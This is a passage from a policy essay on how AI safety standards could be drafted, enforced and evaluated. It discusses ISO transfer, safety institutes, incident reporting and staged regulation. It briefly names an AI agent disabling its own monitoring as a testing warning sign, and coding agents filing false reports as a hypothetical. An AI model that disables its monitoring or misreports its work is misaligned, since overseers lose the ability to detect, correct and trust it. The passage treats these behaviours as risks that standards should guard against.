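Cihon suggested that AI researchers draft standards outside ISO and then transfer them. Bell Laboratories developed the C programming language and Adobe developed the PDF format before they became ISO standards. JTC 1 also lets approved organisations submit finished texts for a vote by national bodies, and had accepted more than a hundred such texts by 2019. Cihon's example of a safety standard was a checklist on which researchers would record, before a project, exactly what the system should do, how they had made it robust and how they would check it. A stricter version could include certification and monitoring of large computing projects.

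Whoever writes the first draft strongly influences the result. When Microsoft took its Open XML document format to ISO, it placed its experts on several national committees, where they influenced the discussion.

Government AI safety and security institutes might be better suited to write safety standards, since they have technical staff but no models to sell. Kristina Fort made this case in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards for Frontier AI Safety* (2024). Fort compared three groupings for the work: the countries that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI, a group that adds China, and one open to all countries. The groupings could operate at the same time, with the institutes keeping their work consistent.

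Institutes are exposed to politics, and the American one's name and priorities changed in 2025. They may also hesitate to offend companies that give them voluntary access to models. Joint drafting by several countries' institutes would protect against a change of government in any one country, but it would do less to reduce their dependence on companies for access. That dependence is a reason to have the institutes write the test and a body with legal powers set the limit.

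### Public seats and incident reports

The EU already pays for public-interest groups to take part in standards work. Its grants average €1.37 million a year to the consumer organisation, €833,000 to the environmental one and €366,000 to the trade unions, and they cover work on all standards, not only AI. Narayanan and colleagues propose that professional organisations set up similar funds for access to AI standards.

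Funding pays for people to attend, but these seats carry no vote, and a generalist can easily lose a technical argument. Paying a few engineers to write clauses and run tests would probably achieve more than paying for many observers. The airline representative Cheit describes had influence because he knew the subject, even when his superiors disagreed with him.

Incident reports could force a committee to reopen a standard that isn't working. The grain elevator explosions of 1977 did little to change the NFPA's standard. A rule that three similar accidents trigger a review within 60 days, for example, would at least have put the standard on the agenda. Companies may report less if each report could lead to stricter requirements, so Narayanan and colleagues recommend anonymised reporting and protection for whistleblowers. But a committee may be unable to tell whether ten anonymous reports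 come from ten companies or one, so someone it trusts would have to keep a record of who sent them.

Waiting for incidents is also a bad way to learn about harms that may be irreversible, such as loss of control. The trigger for those harms would have to be a warning sign in testing, such as an agent disabling its own monitoring.

### Careful and reckless companies

Voluntary standards can slow down careful companies and miss reckless ones, as sceptics argue, because a reckless competitor can release its model and take the customers while a careful developer spends weeks on tests. But adoption can spread beyond the most careful companies. Cihon points to ISO 14001, on environmental management, which had more than 360,000 certificates in 171 countries in 2017. Mid-ranking companies that don't compete on their environmental record adopted it, although certifying one site could cost more than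 $100,000. The standard sets no limit on pollution, however, and Cihon acknowledged that it had not solved the larger environmental problems.

A better reply to the sceptics is that standards can be mandatory. Every company that wants to sell encryption to federal agencies must meet FIPS 140, whether the company is careful or careless. The burden on careful companies depends on how long the test takes, and an automated test of an AI agent should be much quicker than validating an encryption module.

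The sceptics are right about developers that never need a regulated customer, such as a foreign group that releases its models for free. Domestic rules would instead have to bind the companies that host or use those models. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the G7 countries discuss an AI equivalent of the Financial Action Task Force, which publicly lists countries that do too little against illicit finance. Such a list puts pressure on governments, which have more power over their own developers than a standards committee does.

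### Measuring whether standards work

There is little evidence for any of these designs, because hardly anyone measures what AI standards achieve. Lane's report for NIST, *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (2026), finds no formal or shared method for measuring how far AI standards advance innovation and trust. Narayanan and colleagues had already recommended that NIST support testbeds to monitor whether AI standards are effective.

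Lane proposes setting out in advance what a standard should change, measuring it before and after, and comparing the people the standard affects with a similar group it does not affect. Randomised trials can be extremely expensive, but studies that use existing data can be cheap.

A regulator could make such a comparison easier by introducing a requirement in stages. Suppose a limit on false reports applied to coding agents sold to banks a year before it applied to those sold to hospitals. If incidents fell by 45% at banks that year and by 10% at hospitals, the limit probably caused some of the drop at banks. Banks and hospitals would first have to record incidents in the same way, which would itself require a standard.
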